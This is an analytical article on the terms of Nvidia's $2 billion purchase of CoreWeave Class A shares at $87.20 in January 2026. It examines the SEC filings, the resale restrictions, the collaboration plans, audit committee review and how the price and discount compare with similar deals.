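# The terms of Nvidia's $2 billion purchase of CoreWeave shares in January 2026

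## The two companies, the announcement and the filings

On Friday 23 January 2026, Nvidia, the dominant maker of chips for artificial intelligence, paid $2 billion in cash for new shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. CoreWeave issued 22,935,780 Class A shares, the kind that trades on the stock exchange, to Nvidia at $87.20 each. The companies signed the contract and completed the sale on the same day, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the report in which a US listed company discloses an important event within days. They announced the sale on Monday 26 January, together with a statement of joint plans that they call a collaboration framework.

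### What CoreWeave does and why it needs money

CoreWeave, based in Livingston, New Jersey, started in September 2017 and opened its cloud service in 2020. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in March 2025. It sells time on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel and that AI developers use to train and run their models. CoreWeave installs the chips in leased data centers, connects them with fast networks and adds software for managing large jobs.

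Most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from customers who reserve capacity for several years on "take-or-pay" terms, meaning that they pay for it whether or not they use it. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives the average length of these contracts as about five years and the revenue still to come from them as $60.7 billion. The company has few customers. Microsoft alone accounted for about 67% of revenue in 2025, and in September of that year OpenAI signed an order worth up to about $6.5 billion and Meta signed one worth up to about $14.2 billion.

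Customers pay over the life of a contract, but CoreWeave has to buy most of the equipment before it can deliver anything. In 2025 its operations brought in $3.1 billion in cash, while it spent $10.3 billion on investment, chiefly in equipment and data centers. Lenders and investors supplied the difference. By the end of the year CoreWeave owed $21.6 billion, not counting $8.2 billion in operating lease obligations. Revenue had grown from $1.9 billion to $5.1 billion, and the operating loss was only $46 million, but net interest expense of $1.2 billion brought the net loss to about $1.2 billion.

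Nvidia's $2 billion would have covered roughly a fifth of what CoreWeave invested in 2025, and CoreWeave plans to build much faster than it did that year. The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw. CoreWeave had a little over 850 megawatts running at the end of 2025 and contracts for a total of about 3.1 gigawatts. It wants to add more than 5 gigawatts to that total, bringing it above 8 gigawatts by 2030.

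### How CoreWeave depends on Nvidia

Every GPU that CoreWeave uses comes from Nvidia, partly because its current customers' contracts specify Nvidia GPUs. Switching to another chipmaker could put CoreWeave in breach of those contracts. CoreWeave has no guarantee of supply, however, because it buys components through individual purchase orders. After filling an order, a supplier can raise its prices or decline the next one.

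CoreWeave's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that a US listed company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, reports that Nvidia accounted for 17% of CoreWeave's purchases from suppliers in 2025. That looks low for a company whose GPUs are all Nvidia's. CoreWeave probably gets many of its Nvidia chips inside servers it buys from other manufacturers, and those purchases count as the manufacturers' sales.

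Nvidia has its own reasons to care how CoreWeave fares. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) describes CoreWeave as a "key customer" of the chipmaker. Nvidia also buys cloud services from CoreWeave under an agreement dating from April 2023, and paid about $326 million for them in 2025. It was already a CoreWeave shareholder when it signed the January contract.

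### Class A shares, Class B shares and new shares

CoreWeave has two classes of shares. Class A shares trade on Nasdaq under the symbol CRWV and carry one vote each. CoreWeave's co-founders hold all the Class B shares, partly through family trusts and companies; these carry ten votes each and are not publicly traded. On 31 January 2026, eight days after the sale to Nvidia, CoreWeave had 419,028,081 Class A shares and 106,660,052 Class B shares outstanding. The Class B shares made up about a fifth of the total but carried about 72% of the votes.

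A phrase such as "a 10% stake in CoreWeave" is ambiguous because it may refer to the Class A shares, to all shares or to the votes. For a holder of only Class A shares, such as Nvidia, these three percentages are quite different. The number of shares in each class also changes over time, because a Class B share generally converts into one Class A share when its holder transfers it. All remaining Class B shares will convert by 31 May 2032. Conversion increases the number of Class A shares but raises no money for CoreWeave.

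Nvidia bought new shares directly from CoreWeave in a private placement, which is a sale of new shares to a chosen buyer without a public offering. The $2 billion went to CoreWeave, which owes no interest on it and does not have to pay it back. The sale also increased the number of CoreWeave shares. When an investor buys existing CoreWeave shares on Nasdaq, the money goes to the investor who sells them, and the number of shares does not change.

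After the sale, each existing shareholder owns a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. Suppose an investor owns ten of a company's 100 shares, or 10%. If the company sells six new shares to somebody else, the investor owns ten of 106, or 9.4%. Whether dilution leaves the investor poorer depends on the price the company got for the new shares.

A private placement also does not appear in the exchange's record of trades, so nobody watching CoreWeave's shares on Nasdaq that Friday could have seen Nvidia's purchase. Outsiders depend on what the two companies disclosed afterwards.

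### What a reader can learn from each document

The Form 8-K is the best source for the sale itself. It contains the date, the number of shares, the price, the total and the legal basis, which is an exemption in the Securities Act of 1933 for sales that involve no public offering. Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*, a notice by the law firm that advised CoreWeave, has the same share count and total. The 8-K does not include Nvidia's overall holding or the market price of the shares. CoreWeave attached only the press release and a data file as exhibits, not the purchase agreement.

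In the form, CoreWeave "filed" its account of the sale but only "furnished" the press release, so the two have different legal standing. Under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, investors can sue over misleading statements in filed documents. Section 18 does not cover furnished documents, although the general rules against fraud still apply to them.

In their press release, CoreWeave (2026) and Nvidia gave the price per share and the total, but not the number of shares or the closing date. They described the investment in the past tense and nearly everything else as something they "intend" to do. CoreWeave is to build and run "AI factories", Nvidia's term for data centers devoted to AI, and Nvidia is to use its financial strength to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings sooner. The companies will test CoreWeave's software, aiming to include it in the reference designs that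 Nvidia offers to other cloud companies and to businesses. CoreWeave will also adopt new Nvidia products early, including the Rubin computing platform and the Vera processor.

The share purchase is complete, but these plans depend on further contracts, which CoreWeave warned "may not be completed or may contain different terms". The warning also covers the target of 5 gigawatts by 2030, even though CoreWeave repeated that target in a filed part of the Form 8-K.

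Nvidia reported its total holding in a different filing, a Schedule 13G/A, which is an amended Schedule 13G. A passive investor with more than 5% of a class of listed shares uses Schedule 13G to report its beneficial ownership, meaning the shares it has the power to vote or sell. Nvidia's *Schedule 13G/A* (2026) reports 47,213,353 Class A shares, or 11.5% of the class, and Nvidia alone has the power to vote and sell them. Nvidia also certified that it does not hold the shares to change or influence control of CoreWeave. The schedule does not give the purchase price, the number of shares just bought or the holding before the purchase, so on its own it cannot establish how large the January purchase was.

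A Schedule 13G has two dates. The cover shows the date of the event that required the filing, here 23 January, and the share count is as of that date. The signature shows the date on which the investor completed the form, here 26 January. The gap was only a weekend here, but it can be much longer. PortfolioSavvy, a website that extracts data from filings, lists Nvidia's original Schedule 13G for CoreWeave with an event date of 31 March 2025 and a filing date of 15 May, more than six weeks later.

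Large investors also file Form 13F, a list of the US-listed shares they held on the last day of a quarter. HoldingsIntel's *Position history for NVIDIA CORP's holdings in COREWEAVE INC*, which compiles these lists, shows Nvidia holding 24.3 million shares at the end of 2025, almost unchanged from 24.2 million at the end of March. The form is good evidence only of holdings on the quarter's last day, so an investor could buy shares in January and sell them in March without either trade appearing. Investors have 45 days after the quarter ends to file it.

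CoreWeave's annual proxy statement lists Nvidia's holding alongside the founders' and gives each holder's share of the votes. Its section on dealings between CoreWeave and its large shareholders gives the same date, share count and price for the January sale as the Form 8-K. The ownership table is dated 15 April 2026, but its count of Nvidia's shares, 47,213,353, comes from the January Schedule 13G/A. CoreWeave divided that count by the number of Class A shares in April, which had grown to 442,969,348, so the percentage fell from 11.5 to 10.66. Because the count of Nvidia's shares dates from January, the table doesn't show whether Nvidia bought or sold any between then and April.

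### Friday's purchase and Monday's announcement

The dates that matter most fall on either side of a weekend.

| Date | Event | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Last day of the quarter; Nvidia holds 24.3 million Class A shares | Form 13F |
| Friday 23 January 2026 | Nvidia and CoreWeave sign the purchase agreement and complete the sale | Form 8-K |
| Friday 23 January 2026 | Date to which Nvidia's count of 47,213,353 shares applies | Schedule 13G/A |
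| Monday 26 January 2026 | The companies publish the press release; CoreWeave signs the Form 8-K; Nvidia files the Schedule 13G/A | All three |
| Mid-February 2026 | Deadline for listing the holdings of 31 December | Form 13F |

News reports focused on Monday, the day of the announcement. Bloomberg cited what the companies "said Monday" about the purchase, and Deborah Sophia of Reuters wrote the same day that Nvidia "is now nearly doubling its stake". Both reports are right about the announcement, but a reader could easily think that Nvidia bought the shares that day.

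The two companies had fixed the $87.20 price by Friday. CoreWeave's shares rose by nearly 10% before the exchange opened on Monday, after the news was out, so comparing $87.20 with a price from Monday distorts any judgment of whether it was high or low.

The Schedule 13G/A reports Nvidia's holding as 47.2 million shares. The event date on its cover is the day the sale closed, so this figure includes the 22.9 million shares Nvidia bought. Adding the two figures to get 70.1 million would count the purchased shares twice.

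The Form 13F for December can lead readers to the opposite error. It was due about three weeks after the announcement, but it reports Nvidia's holding on December 31, more than three weeks before the purchase. Anyone who reads the documents in order of publication will see 47.2 million shares in January and 24.3 million in February, and may conclude that Nvidia had sold almost half of its holding within a month.

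## Reading the terms of the purchase agreement

CoreWeave did not attach the purchase agreement to its Form 8-K, so the closest available text is a one-paragraph summary in the filing. The summary appears under Item 3.02, which covers shares that a company sells without registering them. Nvidia and CoreWeave signed the agreement and completed the sale on the same day. In many large share sales, weeks pass between signing and completion, and during that time a party can withdraw if the other fails to meet a condition.

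### The amount, the price and the number of shares

According to the Form 8-K, Nvidia bought 22,935,780 shares at $87.20 each, for a total of $2,000,000,016. That is the smallest whole number of shares worth at least $2 billion at that price, so the companies evidently agreed on a round sum and a price per share, then calculated the number of shares. Any discount that Nvidia negotiated is therefore included in the $87.20 price.

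Nvidia paid in cash, not in chips or credit toward future orders. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 31 March shows $1,985 million from the private placement after issuance costs. Those costs were therefore about $15 million, or 0.75% of the price. CoreWeave does not break them down.

### When Nvidia can resell the shares

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States normally has to register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give buyers a prospectus. The exemption CoreWeave used, Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, covers only its sale to Nvidia. If Nvidia wants to resell the shares on Nasdaq, the resale must be registered or qualify for another exemption. Nvidia could also sell them privately to a buyer who accepts the same restrictions.

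Investors usually rely on Rule 144, an SEC rule that lets them sell such shares publicly after a waiting period. The period is six months from when the buyer pays in full, provided the company is up to date with its SEC reports. It ended on 23 July 2026 for the January shares.

How freely Nvidia can sell its shares after that date depends on whether it is an "affiliate" of CoreWeave, roughly a person or company that controls it. A holder that is not an affiliate can sell any number of shares after six months, as long as CoreWeave keeps its reports current. After a year, on 23 January 2027, that condition no longer applies.

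For as long as it remains an affiliate, a shareholder can sell no more than 1% of the class in any three months, or the average weekly trading volume of the previous four weeks if that is greater. It also has to notify the SEC and sell in one of a few permitted ways. CoreWeave had 447,573,939 Class A shares outstanding on 30 April 2026, so the 1% limit would be about 4.5 million shares. At that pace Nvidia would need more than 15 months to sell the January shares, though the limit based on trading volume could let it sell much faster. The cap would apply to Nvidia's older shares as well.

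Neither company has disclosed whether it regards Nvidia as an affiliate. The test is control, not a fixed percentage, but companies often use 10% as a rough marker. CoreWeave states the market value of the shares that outsiders own on the cover of its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the SEC. It excludes holders of 10% or more of its common stock because they "may be deemed to be affiliates", but adds that this is not a conclusive judgment. The 10% marker gives no clear answer for Nvidia, which has 11.5% of the Class A shares but about 9% of all common shares.

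Nvidia is probably not an affiliate of CoreWeave. The founders hold most of the votes, and Nvidia has certified that it does not own the shares to influence control. The best argument that Nvidia is an affiliate is that CoreWeave gets all its GPUs from Nvidia, which gives Nvidia power that its shareholding does not reflect.

### Nvidia's older registration rights

Nvidia may be able to avoid the Rule 144 limits. It is a party to an Investors' Rights Agreement dated 16 May 2024, which CoreWeave describes in its 2026 proxy statement. The agreement lets certain investors from before the stock market listing demand that CoreWeave register their shares for resale. They can also ask CoreWeave to include their shares when it files a registration statement for another purpose, which is known as a piggyback right. Once the SEC has declared a registration statement effective, a holder can sell the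 shares it covers without waiting for Rule 144.

These rights end in March 2029, four years after the initial public offering, or earlier if CoreWeave has a "deemed liquidation event" as defined in its charter. An individual investor also loses them once it can sell all its registrable shares within three months under Rule 144, with no limit on volume or manner of sale. If Nvidia is not an affiliate, it may therefore lose its registration rights when it no longer needs them. In April 2026 CoreWeave still named Nvidia among the investors covered by the agreement.

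The proxy statement does not specify whether the 22.9 million shares bought in January count as registrable. Readers can check the 2024 agreement, which CoreWeave published in March 2025 as an exhibit to the registration statement for its public offering. CoreWeave may also have granted Nvidia new registration rights in January, but this seems unlikely because the proxy statement mentions "limited piggyback registration rights" for the shares that the trading firm Jane Street bought in April 2026 and nothing similar for Nvidia's.

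### Which terms remain unknown

The purchase agreement is also missing from the exhibit lists of the two periodic reports where a reader would most expect to find it. The list in CoreWeave's annual report, signed on 2 March 2026, includes the company's 2023 services agreement with Nvidia, the Investors' Rights Agreement and a 2025 agreement to issue shares to OpenAI, but not the January agreement with Nvidia. The list in the first-quarter report, which covers the period of the sale and was signed on 7 May, also omits it.

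The omission does not mean that CoreWeave broke a rule. Companies generally have to publish a material contract outside their ordinary business only if part of it has yet to be carried out when the report comes out. By March, Nvidia had paid and CoreWeave had issued the shares. If the agreement had given Nvidia important continuing rights, such as a veto over CoreWeave's decisions, the omission would be harder to justify. The omission is therefore some evidence that the agreement contains no such rights, but not strong evidence, because CoreWeave itself initially decides what is material.

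Other parts of the filings help with some of the terms that share purchase agreements often contain.

| Possible term | Effect | What the filings suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-up | Nvidia could not sell for an agreed period | No evidence either way |
| Standstill | Nvidia could not buy more shares or seek control | No evidence either way |
| Board seat | Nvidia could choose a director | Unlikely |
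| Veto | Nvidia could block certain decisions | Unlikely, given its certificate that it does not seek influence over control |
| Right to sell the shares back | CoreWeave might have to return the money | Very unlikely |
| Warrants | Nvidia could buy more shares at a fixed price | Unlikely |

CoreWeave had six directors in April 2026, and its proxy statement identifies none of them as Nvidia's choice. The statement does describe a right to nominate a director that Magnetar, an investment firm and early lender to CoreWeave, held until November 2025. CoreWeave also published the document that ended Magnetar's right, so it would probably have disclosed a similar right for Nvidia. Nvidia had belonged to an older voting agreement that covered the election of directors, but that agreement ended with CoreWeave's public offering.

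Nvidia is very unlikely to have a right to sell the shares back to CoreWeave, given how CoreWeave accounted for them. About 30 million other Class A shares once carried such a right, at $38.95 each. Until that right lapsed in September 2025, CoreWeave kept those shares outside stockholders' equity on its balance sheet because it could not prevent the holders from demanding cash. It then moved them into equity. CoreWeave recorded the $1,985 million from Nvidia directly in equity.

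CoreWeave mentions no warrants in its account of the sale. At the end of March 2026, it had warrants outstanding for about 4 million shares, close to the 4.3 million covered by one set it had issued to Magnetar's funds years earlier.

The most important open questions are whether the agreement includes a lock-up and whether it includes a standstill. A lock-up could prevent Nvidia from selling the shares even after Rule 144 would allow a sale, and a standstill would limit how far Nvidia could increase its holding. CoreWeave expected the lock-up from its public offering to end on 14 August 2025, five months before the purchase, so that lock-up would not cover these shares. It is also unknown what warranties CoreWeave gave Nvidia and whether Nvidia has any right to information that other shareholders do not get.

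### The collaboration framework

CoreWeave reported the collaboration framework separately, under Item 8.01 of the Form 8-K, where companies can disclose events that no other item requires them to report. Item 1.01 is for material agreements outside the ordinary course of business that create enforceable rights or obligations, so CoreWeave's use of Item 8.01 instead suggests that it does not regard the framework as such an agreement. The company refers to the framework's "terms and conditions", so some document presumably exists, but CoreWeave did not attach it to the form.

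The four stated intentions are to build data centers, obtain sites sooner with Nvidia's financial help, test CoreWeave's software, and adopt new Nvidia products early. The software includes SUNK, which schedules large computing jobs, and Mission Control, which manages and monitors the machines. The products include Rubin, Vera, and the BlueField storage systems.

Only the data center plan has a quantity and a date, more than 5 gigawatts by 2030. The companies give no prices or order sizes, and they do not explain what using Nvidia's "financial strength" would involve. Nvidia might lend money, lease a site itself or guarantee CoreWeave's rent, which would mean paying the landlord if CoreWeave could not. These options would expose Nvidia to very different risks.

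The press release is headlined "CoreWeave to Adopt NVIDIA CPU and Storage Platforms", but in the text CoreWeave and Nvidia write only that they "intend to" do so. CoreWeave's warning that further agreements "may not be completed" also covers these products.

The companies present the share sale and the framework as connected. Davis Polk, CoreWeave's law firm, calls the framework "related" to the sale. But Nvidia has already paid, and CoreWeave discloses no term that would return the money if the plans failed. CoreWeave's *Record First Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) also lists the two separately, with the $2 billion investment as "closed" and the expanded relationship with Nvidia under "Other Noteworthy Updates".

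### What came of the plans by August 2026

CoreWeave has made progress on data centers and on the Rubin platform. CoreWeave's *2Q26 Results* (2026) reports about 4.2 gigawatts of contracted power as of 11 August 2026, up from 3.1 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Power in use rose from just over 850 megawatts to more than 1.5 gigawatts by the end of June. It is hard to tell how much of this growth is due to the framework, because CoreWeave was already expanding quickly before January and does not identify any site it obtained with Nvidia's help.

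CoreWeave also reports that it was the first AI cloud provider to "bring up and validate" Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system that combines Vera processors with Rubin GPUs. That fits the plan for early adoption, but running and testing a system comes before renting it to customers at scale. The report also does not show whether CoreWeave will buy Vera processors for use without Rubin GPUs. Early access to Nvidia hardware was not new for CoreWeave, which already advertised its record of deploying new Nvidia systems first.

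There is less evidence of progress on the software plan. CoreWeave's second-quarter highlights include seven new platform capabilities and new tools for AI agents, but nothing about adding SUNK or Mission Control to Nvidia's reference designs.

A guarantee from Nvidia would be the clearest sign that the promise of financial help had become a binding obligation. CoreWeave's first-quarter report shows no such guarantee in its exhibits or in its note on events after 31 March. That note lists $4.0 billion of convertible notes, $2.8 billion of other notes and a $1.0 billion share sale, all from April 2026. The exhibits include a "Limited Guarantee" dated 30 March, but the guarantor is CoreWeave, Inc., the parent company, and the beneficiaries are lenders to one of its subsidiaries.

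Anyone checking for a later guarantee should read Nvidia's accounts as well as CoreWeave's, because Nvidia would bear the liability. Nvidia's September 2025 capacity order is binding, but it predates the framework.

### Review by CoreWeave's audit committee

Nvidia was CoreWeave's supplier, customer and shareholder when it negotiated the purchase, so other shareholders had reason to ask whether the terms were fair to them. They probably had no vote. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote on a discounted private placement only if the new shares equal at least 20% of those outstanding, and Nvidia's came to less than 5%.

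The main safeguard was the audit committee, a group of directors whom the board considers independent. Under a written policy summarized in CoreWeave's proxy statement, the committee reviews transactions with anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Nvidia held 24.3 million shares at the end of 2025, about 6% of the Class A shares, so the policy already applied to Nvidia before the January purchase. In April 2026, the committee's members were Karen Boone, the chair and a former audit partner at Deloitte; Jack Cogen; and Margaret Whitman, a former chief executive of Hewlett-Packard.

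The committee can approve a transaction in advance or ratify it afterwards, but only if it finds the transaction to be in, "or not inconsistent with", the best interests of the company and its shareholders. This is a fairly lenient test. The committee is supposed to consider whether the terms are commercially reasonable, but the policy summary includes no requirement to look for other buyers or obtain an independent valuation.

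The related-party note in CoreWeave's first-quarter accounts does not mention Nvidia or the share sale. The proxy statement uses a 5% threshold, but accounting rules define related parties more narrowly, based largely on control or significant influence. CoreWeave explains in the note that it stopped treating Magnetar as a related party once the firm had given up its board seat, held less than 10% of the total votes and could no longer exercise significant influence. CoreWeave presumably applies the same reasoning to Nvidia.

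In the proxy statement, CoreWeave lists the sale among its dealings with large shareholders but does not report what the committee decided or whether it acted before the signing. SEC rules require a company to identify any such transaction for which it did not follow its own review policy, and CoreWeave identifies none, so the committee probably reviewed the sale. Its reasons for accepting $87.20 a share, and any advice it took on the price, are not in the proxy statement.

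## Judging the price of $87.20 a share

Nvidia paid 6.2% less than the market price. CoreWeave's Class A shares closed at $92.98 on 23 January 2026, according to MEXC's *Nvidia invests $2 billion in CoreWeave, buying shares at $87.20 each* (2026), which was $5.78 above Nvidia's price. At the closing price, the 22,935,780 shares were worth about $2,133 million, or $133 million more than Nvidia paid.

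### How reliable the closing price is

MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news stories, is a weak source for such an important number, but the number is consistent with closing prices on nearby dates. Google Finance's *CoreWeave Inc* lists $101.18 for Friday 16 January, and Digrin's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV)* (2026) lists $93.19 for the end of the month. A large error is therefore unlikely, though the Nasdaq Official Closing Price for 23 January would give the exact figure. An error of one dollar would change the discount by about one percentage point.

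The time of day when the companies agreed on the price is a bigger uncertainty. CoreWeave has disclosed the date of the signing but not the hour. If they signed after regular Nasdaq trading ended at 4 p.m., they knew Friday's close. If they signed in the morning, the last close they knew was Thursday's, and the discount they had in mind may have been quite different, because CoreWeave's shares often move several percent in a day. They rose 12% on 12 January and 6.5% on 16 January.

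### The price against other yardsticks

A single day's close is a poor guide to the value of a share as volatile as CoreWeave's. The table compares $87.20 with the company's IPO price and with earlier prices from Google Finance, Digrin and AlphaPilot's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock* (2026).

| Yardstick | Price | Nvidia's price by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering, March 2025 | $40.00 | 118% higher |
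| Close, 31 October 2025 | $133.71 | 35% lower |
| Close, 31 December 2025 | $71.61 | 22% higher |
| Close, 9 January 2026 | $80.14 | 9% higher |
| Close, 12 January 2026 | $89.93 | 3% lower |
| Close, 15 January 2026 | $95.01 | 8% lower |
| Close, 16 January 2026 | $101.18 | 14% lower |
| Close, 23 January 2026 | $92.98 | 6% lower |

Nvidia would have paid much less at the start of the month and much more a week before it signed. The offering price has little bearing on whether the January price was fair, because by January investors had been trading the shares for ten months and knew about the large orders that OpenAI and Meta had placed in September 2025.

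Companies often base the price of a private placement on the average share price over several weeks, so that one unusual day doesn't decide it. The five January closes in the table average $91.85, or $88.48 with the 31 December close included. These closes are from scattered dates, whereas a proper average would include every trading day and usually give more weight to days with more trading. But they show that an average going back to the start of the year could have been close to $87.20, with little or no discount.

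Neither company has explained how they arrived at the price. Neither the Form 8-K (CoreWeave, 2026), which states the price, nor the companies' press release gives a formula. In remarks from the day of the announcement quoted by MEXC, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the $2 billion "a small percentage" of what the 5-gigawatt plan would need, but did not discuss the price per share. The companies may have used an average share price, taken a fixed percentage off a recent closing price, or bargained.

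### What the sale cost existing shareholders

CoreWeave had 502 million shares of both classes outstanding at the end of 2025, according to its first-quarter report. The sale to Nvidia added 23 million, or 4.6%. Someone who owned 1% of the company before the sale owned about 0.956% after it.

The dilution cost existing shareholders money only to the extent that CoreWeave sold the new shares too cheaply. At Friday's close, the 502 million existing shares were worth $46.7 billion. Adding Nvidia's $2 billion and dividing by the new total of 525 million shares gives $92.73 a share. The discount therefore cost existing shareholders about 25 cents a share, or 0.3%.

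Across all existing shares, that comes to $127 million. Nvidia already held 24.3 million shares, so it bore some of this cost, and the other shareholders bore about $121 million. This calculation leaves out any benefit to CoreWeave from Nvidia's larger commitment. Investors evidently expected one, since they bid the shares up after the announcement.

After transaction costs, CoreWeave booked $1,985 million, or $86.55 a share. That was 65 cents less than Nvidia paid and 6.9% below Friday's close. For comparison, underwriting fees and other costs were roughly 5% of what investors paid in CoreWeave's public offering.

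Borrowing would have been expensive too. CoreWeave's net interest expense in the first quarter of 2026 was $536 million on debt that averaged about $23 billion, an annual rate of roughly 9%. At that rate, $2 billion of new debt would cost around $185 million a year, so the discount equaled about nine months' interest. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of selling shares, because Nvidia, unlike a lender, also shares in any future growth in CoreWeave's value.

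### Why buyers of private placements get a discount

A buyer of unregistered shares usually can't resell them on the exchange for months, and the price may fall during that time. Buyers also spend time and money examining the company, and a large block of shares exposes them heavily to one business. They ask for a lower price to compensate.

Estimates of the average discount vary, partly because researchers studied different periods and kinds of company. In a 1989 study, Karen Wruck found an average of 13.5%, which she attributed to resale restrictions and the buyer's work in monitoring management. In *Market Discounts and Shareholder Gains for Placing Equity Privately* (1993), Hertzel and Smith found an average of about 20%. They put more weight on the cost of finding out what a company is worth. This cost is high for a young company whose value depends on future growth.

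Later samples of US placements show lower average discounts, about 6% and 10%. The 6% average understates what those buyers got, because they also received warrants in 39% of the deals. CoreWeave has disclosed no warrants for Nvidia, so on this comparison Nvidia's 6.2% discount looks ordinary or slightly small.

The averages are only a rough guide because CoreWeave is not a typical seller. Companies that raise money this way tend to be small and have few other sources of finance. In the sample with the 10% discount, the average deal raised $28 million, about 12% of the seller's market value. Nvidia's purchase was about 70 times as large in dollars but only about 4% of CoreWeave's market value. Prices in that sample also ranged from 78% below the market to 93% above it.

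Nvidia needed a discount less than most buyers. It had supplied CoreWeave for years, bought cloud services from it and owned its shares, so it could judge the business with little extra research. If Hertzel and Smith are right that discounts compensate buyers for the cost of assessing a company, Nvidia's should have been small. Resale limits also matter less to a long-term holder, and Nvidia's holding had hardly changed between March and December 2025. A discount to pay Nvidia for monitoring CoreWeave is hard to justify at all, because Nvidia certified that it does not hold the shares to influence control of the company.

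The size of the purchase, however, helps justify a discount. Google Finance put CoreWeave's average daily trading volume at 28 million shares in mid-January, and Nvidia bought about four-fifths of that number. If Nvidia had tried to buy that many shares on Nasdaq, it would probably have pushed up the price, and CoreWeave would have received none of the money. CoreWeave could have sold the shares to the public instead, but public offerings usually come at a discount too, and the share price can drop while the company looks for buyers.

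Hertzel and Smith also found that share prices tend to rise when companies announce private placements, despite the discounts. They link this to an older problem in finance. Managers know more about a company than outside investors do, so investors suspect them of selling shares when the price is too high. A sound company may then put off a good investment rather than sell its shares for less than they are worth. A well-informed private buyer can solve the problem by examining the company and investing its own money, which reassures other investors.

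Nvidia is well informed about CoreWeave, but its purchase is weaker evidence of the shares' value than a purchase by a buyer with no other interest in the company would be. Nvidia sells the chips that CoreWeave installs, so it might accept a mediocre return on the shares to support those sales.

### Nasdaq's rule on large discounted sales

Nasdaq Rule 5635(d) requires a shareholder vote on a sale of 20% or more of a company's shares or voting power, but only if the price is below the "Minimum Price". The rule text from Justia (2020) defines this as the lower of the last official closing price before the parties sign a binding agreement and the average of the last five closing prices before signing.

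If Nvidia and CoreWeave signed after trading ended on Friday, the Minimum Price could not have been higher than $92.98. The average would have covered 16 January and the four trading days from 20 to 23 January, because the exchange was closed for a holiday on Monday the 19th. If they signed earlier on Friday, both figures would have depended on closing prices up to Thursday.

Neither case would have led to a vote, because Nvidia bought only 22.9 million shares. The 20 percent threshold was about 100 million of the 502 million shares. Nvidia's purchase was an even smaller percentage of the votes, because each of the founders' Class B shares carries ten votes.

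Nasdaq (2018) also lists acquisitions, share-based pay and changes of control as reasons for a shareholder vote. Nvidia's purchase was none of these. Below the 20% threshold, the rule sets no limit on the discount, so the lack of a vote is not evidence that the price was fair.

### Jane Street's purchase in April 2026

The closest comparison is CoreWeave's next private placement, less than three months later. On 15 April 2026 the trading firm Jane Street bought 9,174,311 Class A shares at $109 each, for about $1 billion in cash, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The sale took almost the same form as Nvidia's purchase, with CoreWeave and Jane Street signing and completing it on one day under the same exemption from registration.

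Stoculator's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV) NASDAQ* (2026) lists a close of $117.20 for the day before the sale and $118.69 for the day of the sale. Jane Street's discount was therefore 7.0% against the earlier close or 8.2% against the later one. The earlier close is the better benchmark because CoreWeave announced the sale on 15 April, so that day's price may already reflect the news. Nvidia's 6.2% discount was slightly smaller than either figure.

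Jane Street also got limited piggyback registration rights. CoreWeave does not mention such rights in its account of the sale to Nvidia. They had some value to Jane Street, since a trading firm is more likely than Nvidia to want to sell its shares.

This comparison suggests that CoreWeave did not give Nvidia an unusually good price. But the result depends heavily on which share price is used as the benchmark. CoreWeave's shares had risen from $88.90 to $117.20 in the four trading days before Jane Street's purchase. The average of the last five closes was $102.07, and Jane Street paid almost 7% more than that.

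Jane Street signed a $6 billion cloud contract with CoreWeave at the same time as it bought shares in the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*). So each buyer had a business relationship with CoreWeave that could have affected what it was willing to pay for the shares.

### Nvidia's other share purchases

Nvidia made several similar investments around the same time. In September 2025 it agreed to buy $5 billion of shares in the chipmaker Intel at $23.28 each, below their last close of $24.90. In December it bought $2 billion of shares in Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, at $414.79 each, below their last close of $418.01.

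In March 2026 Nvidia invested about $2 billion in Nebius, which, like CoreWeave, rents out AI computing power. Arkolith's *Nvidia's Nebius Stake Turns on Warrant Clock* (2026) describes the investment as a pre-funded warrant for 21,065,936 shares. The buyer of a pre-funded warrant pays almost the full price upfront and can later take the shares for a token amount, here $0.0001 each. Nvidia's payment works out to about $94.94 a share. Arkolith does not compare this price with Nebius's market price.

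| Company | What Nvidia bought | Price per share | Discount to last close | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Common shares | $23.28 | 6.5% | Regulatory approval before completion |
| Synopsys | Common shares | $414.79 | 0.8% | Completed when announced |
| CoreWeave | Class A shares | $87.20 | 6.2% | Completed on signing; resale limits |
| Nebius | Pre-funded warrant | About $94.94 | Not established | No exercise or sale before 11 September 2026 |

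The CoreWeave discount is close to Intel's and much larger than Synopsys's, roughly as one would expect from the condition of the three companies. Synopsys was an established, profitable software business, while Intel was trying to recover from heavy losses and CoreWeave was losing money and borrowing heavily. Three deals are too few to establish how Nvidia sets its prices, but they give no reason to think it treated CoreWeave as a special case.

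The Nebius contract is more restrictive in one respect, because it barred Nvidia from exercising the warrant or selling the underlying shares for six months, even in a private sale. The only known restriction on Nvidia's CoreWeave shares is the securities law on resale.

### CoreWeave's share price since January

Nvidia's purchase has been both very profitable and heavily loss-making within a year. The table values the 22.9 million January shares at later prices.

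| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the January shares | Change from $87.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | $69.15 | $1.59 billion | −21% |
| 6 May | $137.98 | $3.16 billion | +58% |
| 30 June | $95.69 | $2.19 billion | +10% |
| 9 November | $49.43 | $1.13 billion | −43% |
| 4 December | $47.94 | $1.10 billion | −45% |

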